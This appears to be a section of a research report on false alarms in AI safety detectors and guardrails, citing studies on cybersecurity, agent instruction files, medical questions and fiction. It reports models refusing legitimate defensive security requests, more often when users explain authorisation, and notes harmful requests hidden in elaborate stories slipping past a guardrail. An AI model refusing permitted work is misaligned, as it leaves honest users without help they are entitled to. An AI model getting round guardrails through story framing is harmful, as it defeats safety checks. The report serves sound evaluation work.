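Showing that a detector has a very low false positive rate takes a large test. If a detector flags none of *n* independently chosen harmless prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and supporting a claim of 0.0009% takes more than 330,000. The Gemini probes' test included about 61 harmless conversations, so even if the probes had flagged none of them, the true rate could have been as high as about 5%.

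### Harmless text about dangerous subjects

Some users face more false alarms than others. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending computer systems in a supervised competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, with vague answers counted as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

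Explaining the legitimate purpose made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often invent such excuses, and the models may have learned this, but in this case they penalised honest users for giving context.

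Code and documentation can also cause false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a detector that checks instruction files for programming agents. It wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files (1.13%), mostly because they contained encoded text in examples or documentation. At that rate, a project with 50 such files would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

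In medicine, a low false positive rate can come from a detector that rarely flags anything. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 high-risk ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocked 7.4% of the harmless questions and caught 98.6% of the high-risk ones. OpenAI's moderation model wrongly blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions but caught 46% of the high-risk ones.

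Fiction can cause a detector to flag harmless text or miss harmful requests. *GLiGuard* (2026) traces its guardrail's false alarms mainly to alarming words in harmless contexts, and its misses mainly to harmful requests wrapped in elaborate stories. Treating all fiction as safe would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Some evidence suggests that models' judgements depend on more than whether violence is present. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models treated the violence in classic novels as historically instructive. However, they mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their responses about restricted books, while only about 60% to 70% of those books contain it.

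All this evidence comes from short prompts, single files or answers about books, so the rate of wrongful refusal for long harmless documents is still largely unknown. A direct test could use complete patient records, novels about poisoners and code repositories that include malware samples. Each should come with an ordinary task, such as summarising the record or finding a bug, because a safeguard that allows the document may still leave the user with a useless answer.
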